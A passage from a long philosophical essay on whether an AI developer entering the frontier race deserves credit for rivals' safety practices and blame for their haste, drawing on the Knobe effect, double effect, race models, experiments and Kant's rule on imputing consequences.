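Douven, Hindriks and Wenmackers (2023) write in *Moral Bookkeeping* that most philosophers accept that people deserve praise only if they intended to bring about something good, but can deserve blame without intending to bring about something bad. They call this the Mens Rea Asymmetry, after the legal term for a guilty mind.

The usual argument for different standards concerns people's reasons. Susan Wolf and George Sher hold that a praiseworthy person does the right thing for the right reasons, so the good has to be part of what moved them. T. M. Scanlon holds that a blameworthy person flouts the reasons they have, which one can do by ignoring them as well as by defying them. Someone who texts while driving and hits a cyclist is to blame even if they didn't want to hit anyone. If the same driver drifts across the road and happens to block a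 bank robber's escape, nobody praises the driver for it. Douven and colleagues cite the observation that legal words such as "reckless" and "negligent" have no positive counterparts.

This rule supports only half of the entrant's defence. An entrant that publishes a safety policy in the hope that others will copy it has met one requirement for credit. OpenAI had not met that requirement when its runaway agents frightened Anthropic into being more careful. But an entrant can't escape blame just because it didn't want its rivals to hurry. If it knowingly took an unjustified risk of making them hurry, it was reckless. If it should have noticed the risk and didn't, it was negligent. A critic who calls the entrant reckless still has to show that the risk was unjustified.

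John Mackie's "straight rule" makes people responsible for all their intentional actions and nothing else, but he counts as intentional whatever an agent foresees and accepts. Under his rule, an entrant that expected its rivals to hurry and launched anyway would be responsible for their hurrying, even if that was not its aim.

Zardai (2022), in *Making Sense of the Knobe-effect*, reaches a similar result by separating intentional acts from voluntary ones. People act intentionally when they do what they were motivated to do, and voluntarily when they act without ignorance or compulsion. Zardai argues that praise requires both and blame requires only one. A developer that publishes a safety framework solely because California law compels it to may therefore act intentionally and still earn no praise. If a developer freely launches a product knowing that this will make others hurry, it may be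 to blame for their hurry even though it didn't aim to cause it. The developer might reply that competition compels it, but this is hard for Anthropic to argue because its founders left another company to start competing.

The 2022 rumour about Claude is a different case because Anthropic did not intend OpenAI's response and, as far as anyone knows, was not aware that it was provoking one. Zardai would still allow blame if Anthropic was at fault for not knowing.

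### The chairman who didn't care

Ordinary people also seem to blame more readily than they praise. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers, "I don't care at all about harming the environment." He only wants to maximise profit, so the company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. The second story is identical except that the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

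82% of those who read the first story said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read the second said that he did *not* help it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern when he gave 42 other people a story about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill and whose order sends soldiers either into enemy fire or out of it. Across both experiments, ratings of blame for bad side effects averaged 4.8 out of 6, and ratings of praise for good ones averaged 1.4.

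The chairman's story seems relevant to AI developers because it is about a company that foresees a side effect of making money. Most readers rejected the defense that the chairman only wanted profit and so hadn't harmed anything on purpose. But the chairman says he doesn't care about the harm, whereas Amodei says he cares. Wagner (2014), in *Explaining the Knobe effect*, thinks people are right to blame those who act on unacceptable motives and to excuse those whose motives are acceptable. On that reading, people blame the chairman for his indifference to a foreseen harm, and they might judge an entrant much less harshly if it cared about the harm and tried to limit it.

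Knobe's result is also a reason to be careful with the word "intended", because readers who disapproved of what the chairman did were apparently more willing to say that he did it on purpose. For the same reason, a critic who thinks Anthropic was wrong to push the frontier may say that it set out to start a race, while an admirer calls the race a side effect, even if they agree on every fact about what Amodei wanted. An argument that starts from the distinction between intended and foreseen effects then partly rests on the moral judgement it is supposed to support.

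Survey answers can't settle who is actually responsible, either. In *Reactive Commitments*, Botting (2014) points out that they show how people decide whether to hold someone responsible, which may differ from what makes someone responsible. Botting adds that Knobe's readers might have judged both stories by the same standard, that people are responsible for what they do intentionally. The readers would then have disagreed with the philosophers about which effects were intentional, not about what praise and blame require.

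### Adding up the outcome and the attitude

Douven and colleagues suspected that people judge what happened and what the agent thought about it separately, then add the two judgments together. They analysed answers from 251 people, each of whom read three stories about different characters: Knobe's chairman, a mayor whose bridge affects local wildlife, and a president whose dam affects irrigation in neighbouring countries. One story described only the side effect, which nobody had mentioned to the character beforehand. Another described only the character's indifference and left the side effect unknown, and the third included both. People rated each character from −10 (most blame) to 10 (most praise).

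| What the story described | Average rating, harmful effect | Average rating, helpful effect |
|---|---|---|
| The side effect alone | −1.58 | 5.34 |
| Indifference alone, effect unknown | −3.25 | −3.25 (same version) |
| Both | −3.34 | 1.58 |

Adding the first two rows gives 2.09 for the helpful effect, close to the 1.58 that people gave the full story. For the harmful effect, the sum is −4.83, further from the full-story rating of −3.34, although ratings varied so widely that neither gap was statistically significant. The idea fits the data reasonably well, with the sum of each person's two separate ratings accounting for about half of the variation in their overall verdicts.

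Ordinary judgement departs most sharply from the philosophers' rule in the top row. The characters in those stories neither intended the side effect nor knew it would happen. They should get no praise for a good side effect, but people gave them more than five points out of ten. People also gave them some blame for a harmful one. Douven and colleagues think both ratings are undeserved, and suggest that good news puts people in a mood to praise and bad news in a mood to blame.

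This might improve an entrant's reputation, since people seem ready to praise it for improvements it never planned. But it shouldn't take that as evidence that it deserves the praise, because the same readers withdrew most of their praise once they learned that the character didn't care. No version of the stories had a character who foresaw the harm, regretted it and went ahead for a good reason, so the study doesn't show how people would judge an entrant that fits Amodei's description of Anthropic.

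### Deciding and carrying out

These stories have only one person to judge, but the dispute about Anthropic involves at least two companies. In *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues had people judge both the chairman, who explicitly made the decision in this version, and the vice-president, who planned and carried out the programme. They averaged ratings of blame or praise with ratings of intent to get a responsibility score from 0 to 100.

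With 56 participants, the chairman scored 78 for responsibility when the environment suffered and 44 when it benefited, while the vice-president scored 77 and 75. In a repeat with 164 people, the chairman scored 73 and 29, and the vice-president 64 and 54. The lopsided standard therefore applied mainly to the chairman, who made the decision. People held the vice-president, who carried it out, nearly as responsible for good results as for bad ones. Gantman and colleagues infer that people see someone in that role less as a moral agent and more as part of the mechanism. It may also matter that only the chairman says he doesn't care in Knobe's original story.

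OpenAI's executives decided when to launch ChatGPT, and Anthropic decided when to launch Claude. It would therefore be inaccurate, though convenient, for a critic to treat OpenAI as merely carrying out a race that Anthropic had decided on, or for Anthropic to describe itself as carrying out what the market had decided. Both companies are in the chairman's position, where people assign blame more readily than praise.

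Gantman and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, by Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw, that more closely resembles the relation between an entrant and a rival. In it, a government causes a food shortage, and hungry workers attack a village. When the government had caused the shortage in order to manipulate the workers, people held the government more responsible than the workers. When it hadn't intended to manipulate them, people put more of the blame on the workers. Not having intended a rival's bad response seems to lower an entrant's share of blame in most people's eyes, much as acting through an intermediary did in Coffman's game, but it doesn't reduce that share to zero.

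### When safety sells

A good intention may not be enough for praise. Douven and colleagues note that praise may be appropriate only when someone does more than morality demands. If testing a dangerous model before selling it is a developer's duty, Anthropic deserves no special credit for doing so, though it might deserve credit for persuading others to do it. If Soares is right that building such a technology creates a greater duty to improve the circumstances, less of what Anthropic does for safety goes beyond its duty.

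Commercial motives also complicate the question of praise. Zardai mentions Immanuel Kant's example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does nothing wrong but seems to deserve little moral praise. Anthropic's leaders have been open about the commercial appeal of safety. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" says Daniela Amodei, the company's president, in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. Fortune titled a section of its profile of the company "Safety leads to sales".

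Anthropic's legal form also requires it to have mixed motives. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts think this gives the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its own success. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the "real test" will come if the public benefit "becomes costly".

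Sacrifice is probably better understood as evidence of a good motive than as a requirement for praise. Someone who finds it easy to be generous is no less generous. But if a safety measure also makes money, outsiders can't tell whether the company adopted it for safety or for profit, though they have a better idea if it loses money.

This creates a problem for the race to the top, which works best when safety is profitable. Rivals have good reason to copy safeguards that win customers and avoid those that lose them. The practices most likely to spread are therefore the weakest evidence of the entrant's character. The costly decisions on Amodei's list are stronger evidence, but rivals advertise against at least one of them, the strict biological safeguards.

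If an entrant worked out how to make a safeguard profitable *because* it wanted rivals to adopt it, then the profit was a means to a good end, and the entrant deserves credit for finding a way to make it. An engineer who makes a water filter cheap enough to sell in poor villages isn't less admirable for running a solvent business. But it is hard to know whether the entrant would still have cared about the safeguard if it had sold badly.

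### When safety loses sales

Anthropic did lose business over a restriction on how the US government could use its models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that, however the case ends, the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

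A company that cared only about revenue would probably have given way, so the refusal is a reason to credit Anthropic for its own conduct. But the refusal may not have made any rival more careful, because a company that saw a competitor lose the federal government as a customer might easily conclude that it should be less careful.

McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports critics' view that going public will test Anthropic's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. Three weeks before the shares began trading, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company was downplaying to investors its willingness to "pay real costs for safety". Eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced the six-week delay to the company's next training run. That decision counts against the suspicion that Anthropic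 had quietly changed its priorities, although a delay that short is a modest test of them.

### Profiting from a rival's mistake

Cases are harder when the entrant wants the good effect and also gains from the bad one. In one hypothetical case, a developer is about to launch a model with a new safeguard. It expects its main rival to copy the safeguard, which would lower the chance of a serious accident by three percentage points. It also expects the rival to rush out a half-tested model in response, which would raise the chance by two points. The developer hopes the rival will copy the safeguard and does not set out to cause the rush. But its sales team has calculated that the rushed model will work badly and that customers worth $2 billion will leave the rival for the developer.

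A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, compares the two changes in risk and finds the launch better than doing nothing. The launch could still be wrong, because a third option might be better. If the developer could launch two months later, after showing the rival how to build the safeguard, it might get most of the three-point reduction in risk without the two-point increase. To a consequentialist, the difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it doesn't matter in itself. A consequentialist would also praise or blame the developer according to what that would achieve, and might blame it simply to make the next company more careful.

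A defender of double effect considers the same figures but also how the plan works. If the developer would launch even if the rival stayed calm, the rush is a side effect, and the launch may be permissible provided the developer has done what it reasonably can to prevent the rush. But if the developer can't afford to build the safeguard without the $2 billion, it needs the rival to stumble. A defender of the doctrine may then condemn the launch even though it would still lower the overall risk. A consequentialist would not. The developer could reply that it needs only the customers, not the danger that a half-tested model poses to the public. Philosophers disagree about how narrowly to describe what someone intends. Lawrence Masek, who favours a narrow description, also separates side effects that motivate an agent from those that don't, and the $2 billion could motivate the developer.

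Someone who judges by attitudes, as Talbert does, would check the developer's emails for how the managers felt about the rush. If they worried about it and tried to prevent it, they showed proper concern for the people at risk. If they passed the sales forecast around with delight, they are to blame, even if the rival unexpectedly tests its model properly, though they might still deserve some praise for wanting the safeguard to spread. If the figures were changed so that the launch raised the overall risk, the consequentialist's verdict would reverse and the launch would fail the doctrine's fourth condition, but the verdict based on attitudes would change only if the managers knew, or should have known, that the risk was higher.

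The example is harsher than Anthropic's actual position, since its rivals' haste probably costs it money by bringing competing products to market sooner. But Anthropic gains from being ahead, and being ahead adds to that haste. Karpf pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race whose dangers Amodei described, and was preparing to sell shares based on a market it put at $30 trillion. Mowshowitz reads its filing as saying that it plans to have AI improve AI, and that the business will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The company therefore has a commercial reason to stay at the frontier, as well as the reason Amodei gives, that its example has more influence from there. A judge who cares about attitudes would want to know whether Anthropic would accept a smaller lead that gave it the same influence over its rivals but much less money.

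## Setting an example and applying competitive pressure

An entrant that settled for a smaller lead would put less pressure on its rivals but might still influence them by example. Many people feel that example and pressure also differ morally. A company copies a safety policy because it has seen the policy work, but it hurries to avoid losing customers. A critic may conclude that the entrant is more responsible for forcing its rivals to hurry than for inspiring their safety policies. The entrant may conclude that it is more responsible for the policies, because it sets the example itself while the market applies the pressure.

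### Four ways to influence a rival

You can change what people freely do in at least four ways: give them a reason, show them that something is possible, supply the means, or change what they lose by holding back. The new restaurant could tell its neighbour about a local outbreak of food poisoning, prove that a spotless kitchen can make money, lend it a steam cleaner, or take its customers. Only taking its customers makes the neighbour worse off if it carries on as before.

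Each of these can lead an AI company towards caution or towards haste:

| What the entrant does | Towards a safer response | Towards a riskier response |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason | Publishes evidence that a danger is real | Publishes evidence that a training method makes models much stronger |
| Shows that something is possible | Sells a model with strict safeguards at a profit | Builds a capability that others had thought years away |
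| Supplies the means | Shares a safeguard that works | Sells a model whose outputs others can train on |
| Changes the cost of holding back | Attracts recruits who care about safety | Attracts customers who want the newest model |

Competitive pressure can spread good practice, and a company's example can lead others to rush. Amodei said that some companies took up interpretability because they feared looking less responsible than a competitor, and that fear is a form of pressure. ChatGPT's success was an example that showed every other company how much the public wanted a chatbot. To use the distinction between example and pressure, an entrant has to work out why its rival acted in each case.

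### Is pressure worse than example?

Hart and Honoré thought that the method of influence matters. Williams (1989), in *Finis for Novus Actus?*, quotes their view that someone who gets another person to commit a crime can reasonably be said to "cause" it only if they used threats, lies or authority. If the instigator offers a bribe or disinterested advice, the other person merely acts "in consequence" of it. Williams thought it clearer to say that the instigator may cause the crime in fact either way, but that the law should count the instigator's words as its cause only if they involved threats, lies or authority.

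Competitive pressure is hard to place on this list. It differs from advice because ignoring it is expensive, and from a threat because it doesn't depend on whether the rival complies. A robber threatens to shoot you only if you keep your wallet, but when Anthropic releases a better model, it takes some of OpenAI's customers whether or not OpenAI skips any tests. Anthropic would also prefer that OpenAI not skip them. So by Hart and Honoré's test, Anthropic probably doesn't cause the skipped tests. It doesn't cause OpenAI's safety policy either, since publishing a policy for others to copy is much closer to advice.

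The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in "Causing Voluntary Actions", an essay collected in *Doing & Deserving* (1970), that we can trace a result back past a voluntary act to an earlier one. In his view, the more we can expect a piece of behaviour, voluntary or not, the less it breaks the connection between the earlier act and the result.

By that standard, competitive pressure usually connects an entrant to its rival's response more closely than example does, because the response to pressure is usually more predictable. Executives can read a competitor's safety policy and do nothing, but they will respond if they are losing their biggest customers. This is only a difference of degree, though. A company will predictably start an interpretability team if half the researchers it wants to hire ask about one, but it may ignore a competitor who takes a few small accounts.

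Pressure also removes options, whereas a good example only adds one. A rival under pressure may no longer be able to test a model for six months without losing customers. That makes it somewhat less blameworthy for testing too little, and it can fairly ask whoever took the option away to explain why. But the blame the rival escapes doesn't automatically pass to the entrant.

If applying pressure makes an entrant more answerable for a rival's response, it should also earn the entrant more credit when the response is good. An entrant that forces a rival to start a safety team by hiring away the rival's staff would then deserve more credit for the team than one whose research inspired the rival to start it. The team may be worth less, though, because a company that acts only under pressure may stop when the pressure ends. Setting an example can also connect an entrant strongly to what a rival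 does. In Blomberg's story, Stringer puts no pressure on Omar and only tells him the truth, but Blomberg still holds Stringer fully to blame for the murder.

It is hard to blame anyone for competitive pressure, mainly because ordinary business consists of it. If a bakery's excellent bread drives the bakery next door to bulk out its flour with chalk, few people would blame the better baker. *Reckless Complicity* (Kadish, 1997) describes a similar concern behind the criminal law, that people could hardly get on with their affairs if they always had to worry about what wrongs their own lawful acts might lead others to commit. Kadish gives this as one reason why English and American courts generally convict an accomplice only for intentional help. In one of Kadish's examples, an employee who is ill in bed gives a known burglar the combination of the employer's safe so that the burglar can fetch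 some papers. The burglar later returns and empties the safe. The employee knew the risk but didn't intend the theft, and so lacks the intention the rule requires.

Kadish doubts that this concern for ordinary life is the real basis for the rule. He thinks a law against recklessly helping criminals could be compatible with that concern, though he doesn't recommend passing one. The obstacle is an ethic of individualism, under which people are not responsible for what others do. He considers this ethic deeply ingrained but hard to justify.

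The concern is weaker still as a moral defence for a frontier AI company. A baker can't be expected to monitor a neighbour's business, but Anthropic has only a handful of close competitors and already considers whether its research papers might speed them up. It could ask the same question before a launch and still run its business.

### Can an entrant have the influence without the pressure?

Amodei's own defence suggests that setting an example and applying competitive pressure go together. He says that the race to the top works far better from the front, and that being ahead accelerates the field. If he is right, the position that makes rivals pay attention to Anthropic's precautions also makes them hurry, so Anthropic could not take credit for the attention and attribute the hurry to the market.

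Spreading good practice is most closely connected to hurrying rivals when the practice spreads through fear. Amodei's plan relies partly on companies being afraid of losing recruits and customers to Anthropic, and companies that are afraid of falling behind tend to move faster. Although Anthropic doesn't intend to hurry them, it intends some of the fear that does, so the hurry is harder to dismiss as an unlucky side effect.

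A defender can reply that publishing a policy and releasing a model are different acts and should be judged separately. Anthropic's publication of its Responsible Scaling Policy did not speed up anyone's launch. If Claude 3 later made a rival hurry, that was an effect of the model's release, not of the policy. Similarly, a surgeon who operates brilliantly in the morning and drives home drunk in the evening deserves praise for the operation and blame for driving drunk.

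Anthropic has to account for the competitive pressure that releasing Claude 3 put on rivals, even if its policy also influenced them. If the policy would have had the same influence without the release, that influence can't justify the release. If other companies would have ignored the policy without the release, its influence may help to justify the release, but the pressure on rivals has to be weighed against that influence.

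Practices vary widely in how much they depend on a frontier position. Research depends on it least. Olah was working on interpretability before Anthropic existed, and a university laboratory could have inspired some of the same work elsewhere, though it would have threatened OpenAI's recruitment less. Written safety policies depend on it somewhat more. METR promoted the idea without building any frontier models, but a developer that adopts such a policy shows that a company with a lot to lose can operate under one.

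Other precautions make little sense for a company that is far behind. For example, a company can't hold back a dangerous model unless it has built one. Altman took about a day to promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, and he probably wouldn't have responded so quickly to a company whose models were two years out of date. Strict safeguards also set a persuasive example only when the product is good enough to keep customers who were tempted to leave.

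Releasing the world's most capable model puts the most pressure on competitors, and it helps to spread good practice mainly by keeping the company prominent. The company could launch a little later, or match its competitors without beating them. Either choice would reduce the pressure but not remove it, since, if Hao is right, even a rumour about an unreleased Claude made OpenAI hurry.

The argument that the effects are inseparable holds for some precautions but not others. Someone who defends a particular launch for the influence it brings should be able to name a precaution that would not have spread if the launch had come three months later.

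### A race model in numbers

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model in 2016 that helps show how an entrant could do harm and good at once. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate and build on it in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. In the model, several teams race to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. Each team has a *capability*, which is how quickly it could develop this AI without precautions, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

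The winner's safety is the chance of avoiding disaster, so if the winner's safety is 0.4, there is a 60% chance of disaster. The model also includes *enmity*, which measures how bad a team thinks another team's win would be compared with a disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, a team thinks losing is half as bad as disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the result is simple:

winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

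The lead is the difference in capability between the top two teams. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4. If the leader chooses 0.4, the second team can overtake it only by reducing its own safety below 0.2. Winning would then be worth less than 0.2 to the second team, because it would probably cause a disaster. Losing is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, so the second team has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could win with a safety of just under 0.4. It would do so, because losing would be worth only 0.3. A leader that wants to stay ahead therefore can't choose a safety above 0.4.

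Suppose a safety-focused entrant joins the race halfway between these two teams. The lead falls to 0.1 and the winner's safety to 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%, however good the entrant's intentions. But if its presence also halves the teams' enmity to 0.25, the winner's safety returns to 0.4. As long as the lead is smaller than the enmity, an entrant has to reduce enmity by at least the same proportion as it reduces the lead to avoid raising the chance of disaster.

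Later entrants tend to reduce the lead by less than earlier ones. If the teams' capabilities are spread at random over a fixed range, a third team reduces the average lead by a quarter, and a sixth reduces it by only a seventh. An entrant can also increase the lead by getting far ahead of everyone else. With an enmity of 0.5, a team that was 0.3 ahead could maintain a safety level of 0.6. This would count in favour of Anthropic's strategy if its lead were large, but the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and in this model close races are dangerous.

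It isn't obvious that Anthropic has made its competitors less hostile. Its argument for racing gives it a motive to think badly of them, as Zarkesh noted, and so to dread their winning. Bova and colleagues suggest reducing enmity with a Windfall Clause, a promise by every developer to give away part of any extremely large profits from transformative AI. Suppose enmity starts at 0.5 and all the teams promise half of the winnings to certain causes. If they valued those causes as highly as winning, enmity would halve to 0.25. If they thought giving the money to those causes was 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity would fall only to about 0.31. In that second case, with a lead of 0.1, the winner's safety would be 0.32.

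An entrant could also publish methods that halve how much each unit of safety slows a team down. The same reasoning would then give a winner's safety of 0.4, even with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5. Under this model, sharing a safeguard that slows teams down only a little might help more than setting a good example.

These numbers are all illustrative, since nobody has measured the enmity between Anthropic and OpenAI. The model is also simplified. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a careless company in third place is harmless, and safety always slows a team down and never attracts a customer. Bova and colleagues note that real companies also advertise, lobby, share information, and monitor or punish one another, all of which the model leaves out. Most importantly for the race to the top, each team in the model chooses its safety level only once, so no team can watch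 what another does and copy it.

### A race between 338 players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which players could watch and respond to each other. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, from 172 pairs. Each player ran a company in a technological race against one other player. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps.

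Unsafe development also paid better. In each round, two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When an unsafe player faced a safe one, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

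From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time in each of the other groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more cautious at 90% than at 60%, but found no such difference. Players' general willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices either.

The clearest other pattern was that players copied each other. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. A safe choice by one player likewise made a safe choice by the other more likely. The analysis accounted for who was ahead, so falling behind does not fully explain the copying.

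The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each step that a player was further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The copying result is not entirely secure either, since it shrank and narrowly missed statistical significance in an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs.

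Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns don't prove that one player's choice caused the other's. Every player had only one opponent throughout, so the experiment can't show what happens when a new competitor arrives. A setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt people outside the race.

If companies behave at all like these players, an entrant that expects rivals to match its caution should expect them to match its haste too. The players had to choose between being safe and being fast, whereas Anthropic tries to be both, and a competitor can easily copy the speed without the safety. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players with different strategies. With strong selection for successful strategies, players who set a good example by starting safe and then copied their opponents did best only when the maximum risk of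 carelessness ruining the winner was 90%. At 60% it was better to start unsafe and then copy, and at 10% it was better to be unsafe throughout.

### Does a better Claude mean less testing at OpenAI?

A stronger product from one company doesn't have to make another company less careful. Suppose an impressive new Claude leads OpenAI to release its next model three months early. OpenAI can't save much of that time on training, because a worse model would compete poorly with Claude. It might shorten its safety tests, but it might instead spend less time on product design, take computing power from a less important project, or hire more engineers. Moving safety researchers to capabilities work wouldn't help much either, since they have different skills and often joined for different reasons. A critic who says that Claude made OpenAI less safe should therefore be able to say what OpenAI cut.

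Economists have further reasons to doubt that competition always makes companies careless. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that a race to the bottom on safety depends on a real advantage to being first. Companies that enter later can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want, and wait for clearer regulations. Customers who know which products are safe will pay more for them, and unsafe products can bring lawsuits and a bad reputation. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and they describe their account of competitive pressure as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios.

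They also explain why these incentives may be weak in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and many of the people it could harm will never have bought it. A company in a hurry therefore has a reason to cut work that its customers can't see, such as testing, before anything they would notice. Nobody outside the company can tell that a model had two weeks less testing, even if they can tell within an hour that it writes better code than its competitor. Google, for example, shortened its internal reviews when it hurried to catch up with ChatGPT.

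A company can also become less careful without cutting anything. If all its new staff and computing power go to making models stronger, its safety team has to check more powerful systems with the same resources. Askell and colleagues note that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed when its lead is large, so a company whose lead is shrinking may well spend its next budget this way.

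An entrant can influence which of these responses its rivals choose. Before a launch, it could share with them a version of its safety tests that takes days to run instead of weeks, so that a company in a hurry would gain less by skipping the tests. The launch would still put pressure on rivals, but they would find it easier to respond carefully when they were most tempted to rush.

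## Does the answer depend on whether entering was right?

An entrant that shares its safety tests before a launch does more than anyone could force it to do. Immanuel Kant thought that this affects which results of an act we should credit or charge to the person who did it. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he compares what people do with what the law, including the moral law, requires of them. An act is *owed* if it is exactly what the law requires, *meritorious* if it goes beyond what anyone could compel, and *wrongful* if it falls short. Hartman, in *Kant Does Not Deny Resultant Moral Luck*, explains the rule that Kant builds on these definitions:

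- If the act was meritorious, its good results count in the agent's favour, but its bad results don't count against the agent.
- If the act was wrongful, its bad results count against the agent, but its good results don't count in the agent's favour.
- If the act was owed, neither its good nor its bad results count.

Student notes from Kant's lectures illustrate the rule with debts. If you repay a loan when it is due and the lender makes a fortune with the money, you get no credit for the fortune, but you do if you repay early. If you repay late and the lender goes bankrupt because of it, you are to blame for the bankruptcy.

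### The murderer at the door

Kant's most notorious example comes from his 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*. A friend is hiding in your house from a murderer, who asks you whether your friend is there. You cannot keep quiet, because the murderer is threatening to kill you too unless you say yes or no. Philosophers call this the case of the murderer at the door, although Timmermann (2025) points out in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’* that Kant never mentions a door.

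Kant says you must tell the truth. If you do, and the murderer finds your friend, you have harmed your friend only by accident, and "public justice can find no fault with you". But suppose you lie and say your friend is out when, unknown to you, he really has slipped out, and the murderer meets him in the street and kills him. Kant thinks you could then justly be accused of causing his death.

The truthful householder is protected from blame by the duty to tell the truth. The murderer's freedom can't explain this protection, because the murderer kills freely in both versions. If Kant is right, Anthropic gains nothing by pointing out that OpenAI was free to keep testing. It would do better to show that it was right to enter the race.

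Andrews Reath proposed an explanation for the rule in "Agency and the Imputation of Consequences in Kant's Ethics" (1994). As Hartman presents it, people who do what they owe act on morality's authority, which relieves them of responsibility for the results, even foreseeable ones. People who do more or less than they owe act on their own authority and so take responsibility for the results, but only for the good results of a good act and the bad results of a bad one. A bank clerk who pays out a pension according to the rules isn't responsible for how the pensioner spends it, but a clerk who invents a rule is responsible for what results from it.

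### Four ways to judge the decision to enter

The verdict on an entrant therefore depends on the moral standing of its decision.

| Entering was | A possible reason | Rivals' safer responses | Rivals' riskier responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meritorious | The founders took on a hard task to protect others, and broke no duty in doing so | Credit | No blame |
| Owed | Anyone able to make the technology safer had a duty to build it | No credit | No blame |
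| Wrongful | Nobody may put everyone's life at risk without their agreement | No credit | Blame |
| Merely permissible | Entering was neither required nor forbidden | Kant doesn't say | Kant doesn't say |

This rule lets an entrant claim credit without accepting blame, and it lets a critic assign blame without giving credit. Neither is inconsistent, because both apply the same rule to both kinds of response. The consistency argument works only if the two responses don't differ in any other relevant way, and Kant would say they do, because one matches the moral character of the entrant's decision and the other doesn't. For the same reason, an entrant never gets both credit and blame for a single act under his rule.

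To keep only the credit, the entrant has to show that entering was meritorious, meaning that it went beyond duty. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff expect every competitor to be less responsible than they are. If that gave them a duty to build the technology, then by Kant's rule they earn no credit for any policy a rival copied, so too strong a case for entering would defeat their claim to credit.

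The same problem affects Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022. If the danger of an arms race made a release wrong, Anthropic owed it to everyone to hold Claude back, so it gets no credit for the months the world gained. It can claim credit for those months only if releasing Claude would have been permissible. Amodei therefore weakens his claim to credit when he stresses how dangerous a release would have been.

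Even where the rule assigns credit or blame, it may not affect the amount. Hartman argues that Kant never made clear whether results change *how much* praise or blame people deserve, or only what they deserve it for. If two drivers are equally reckless but only one kills a pedestrian, they might deserve equal blame even though only one is to blame for a death.

Kant's rule leaves out merely permissible acts, which include most business decisions. Opening a bakery, for example, neither meets, exceeds nor falls short of a requirement. A Kantian could treat it like an owed act, since the baker has done everything the law demands, and then the baker would get neither credit for good results nor blame for bad ones. Reath's explanation suggests instead that the baker should take responsibility for the results, having acted on their own authority by opening a shop when nothing required it. But the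 act is morally neutral, so neither good nor bad results match its moral kind. One could conclude that the baker answers for both or for neither. If it is both, the consistency argument is right about permissible entry.

### The Salvation Army and the Liverpool preacher

English judges have had to decide whether people who act lawfully are responsible for violence they expect from others. On 23 March 1882, about a hundred members of the Salvation Army, a Christian movement, marched through Weston-super-Mare with music and flags. According to *Limits of the Law*, a later newspaper article, a gang calling itself the Skeleton Army had fought them before, and there was more trouble that day. Two magistrates put up notices ordering people not to assemble, but the Salvationists planned another march for that Sunday anyway. According to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, William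 Beatty and others were arrested for defying the notice, and the magistrates convicted them and ordered them to provide sureties, or guarantees, that they would keep the peace.

In June the High Court overturned the convictions in *Beatty v Gillbanks*. The marchers knew they would meet opposition and had good reason to expect violence. But they had assembled lawfully, and Mr Justice Field said there was no authority for convicting someone of a lawful act because they knew it might lead another person to act unlawfully.

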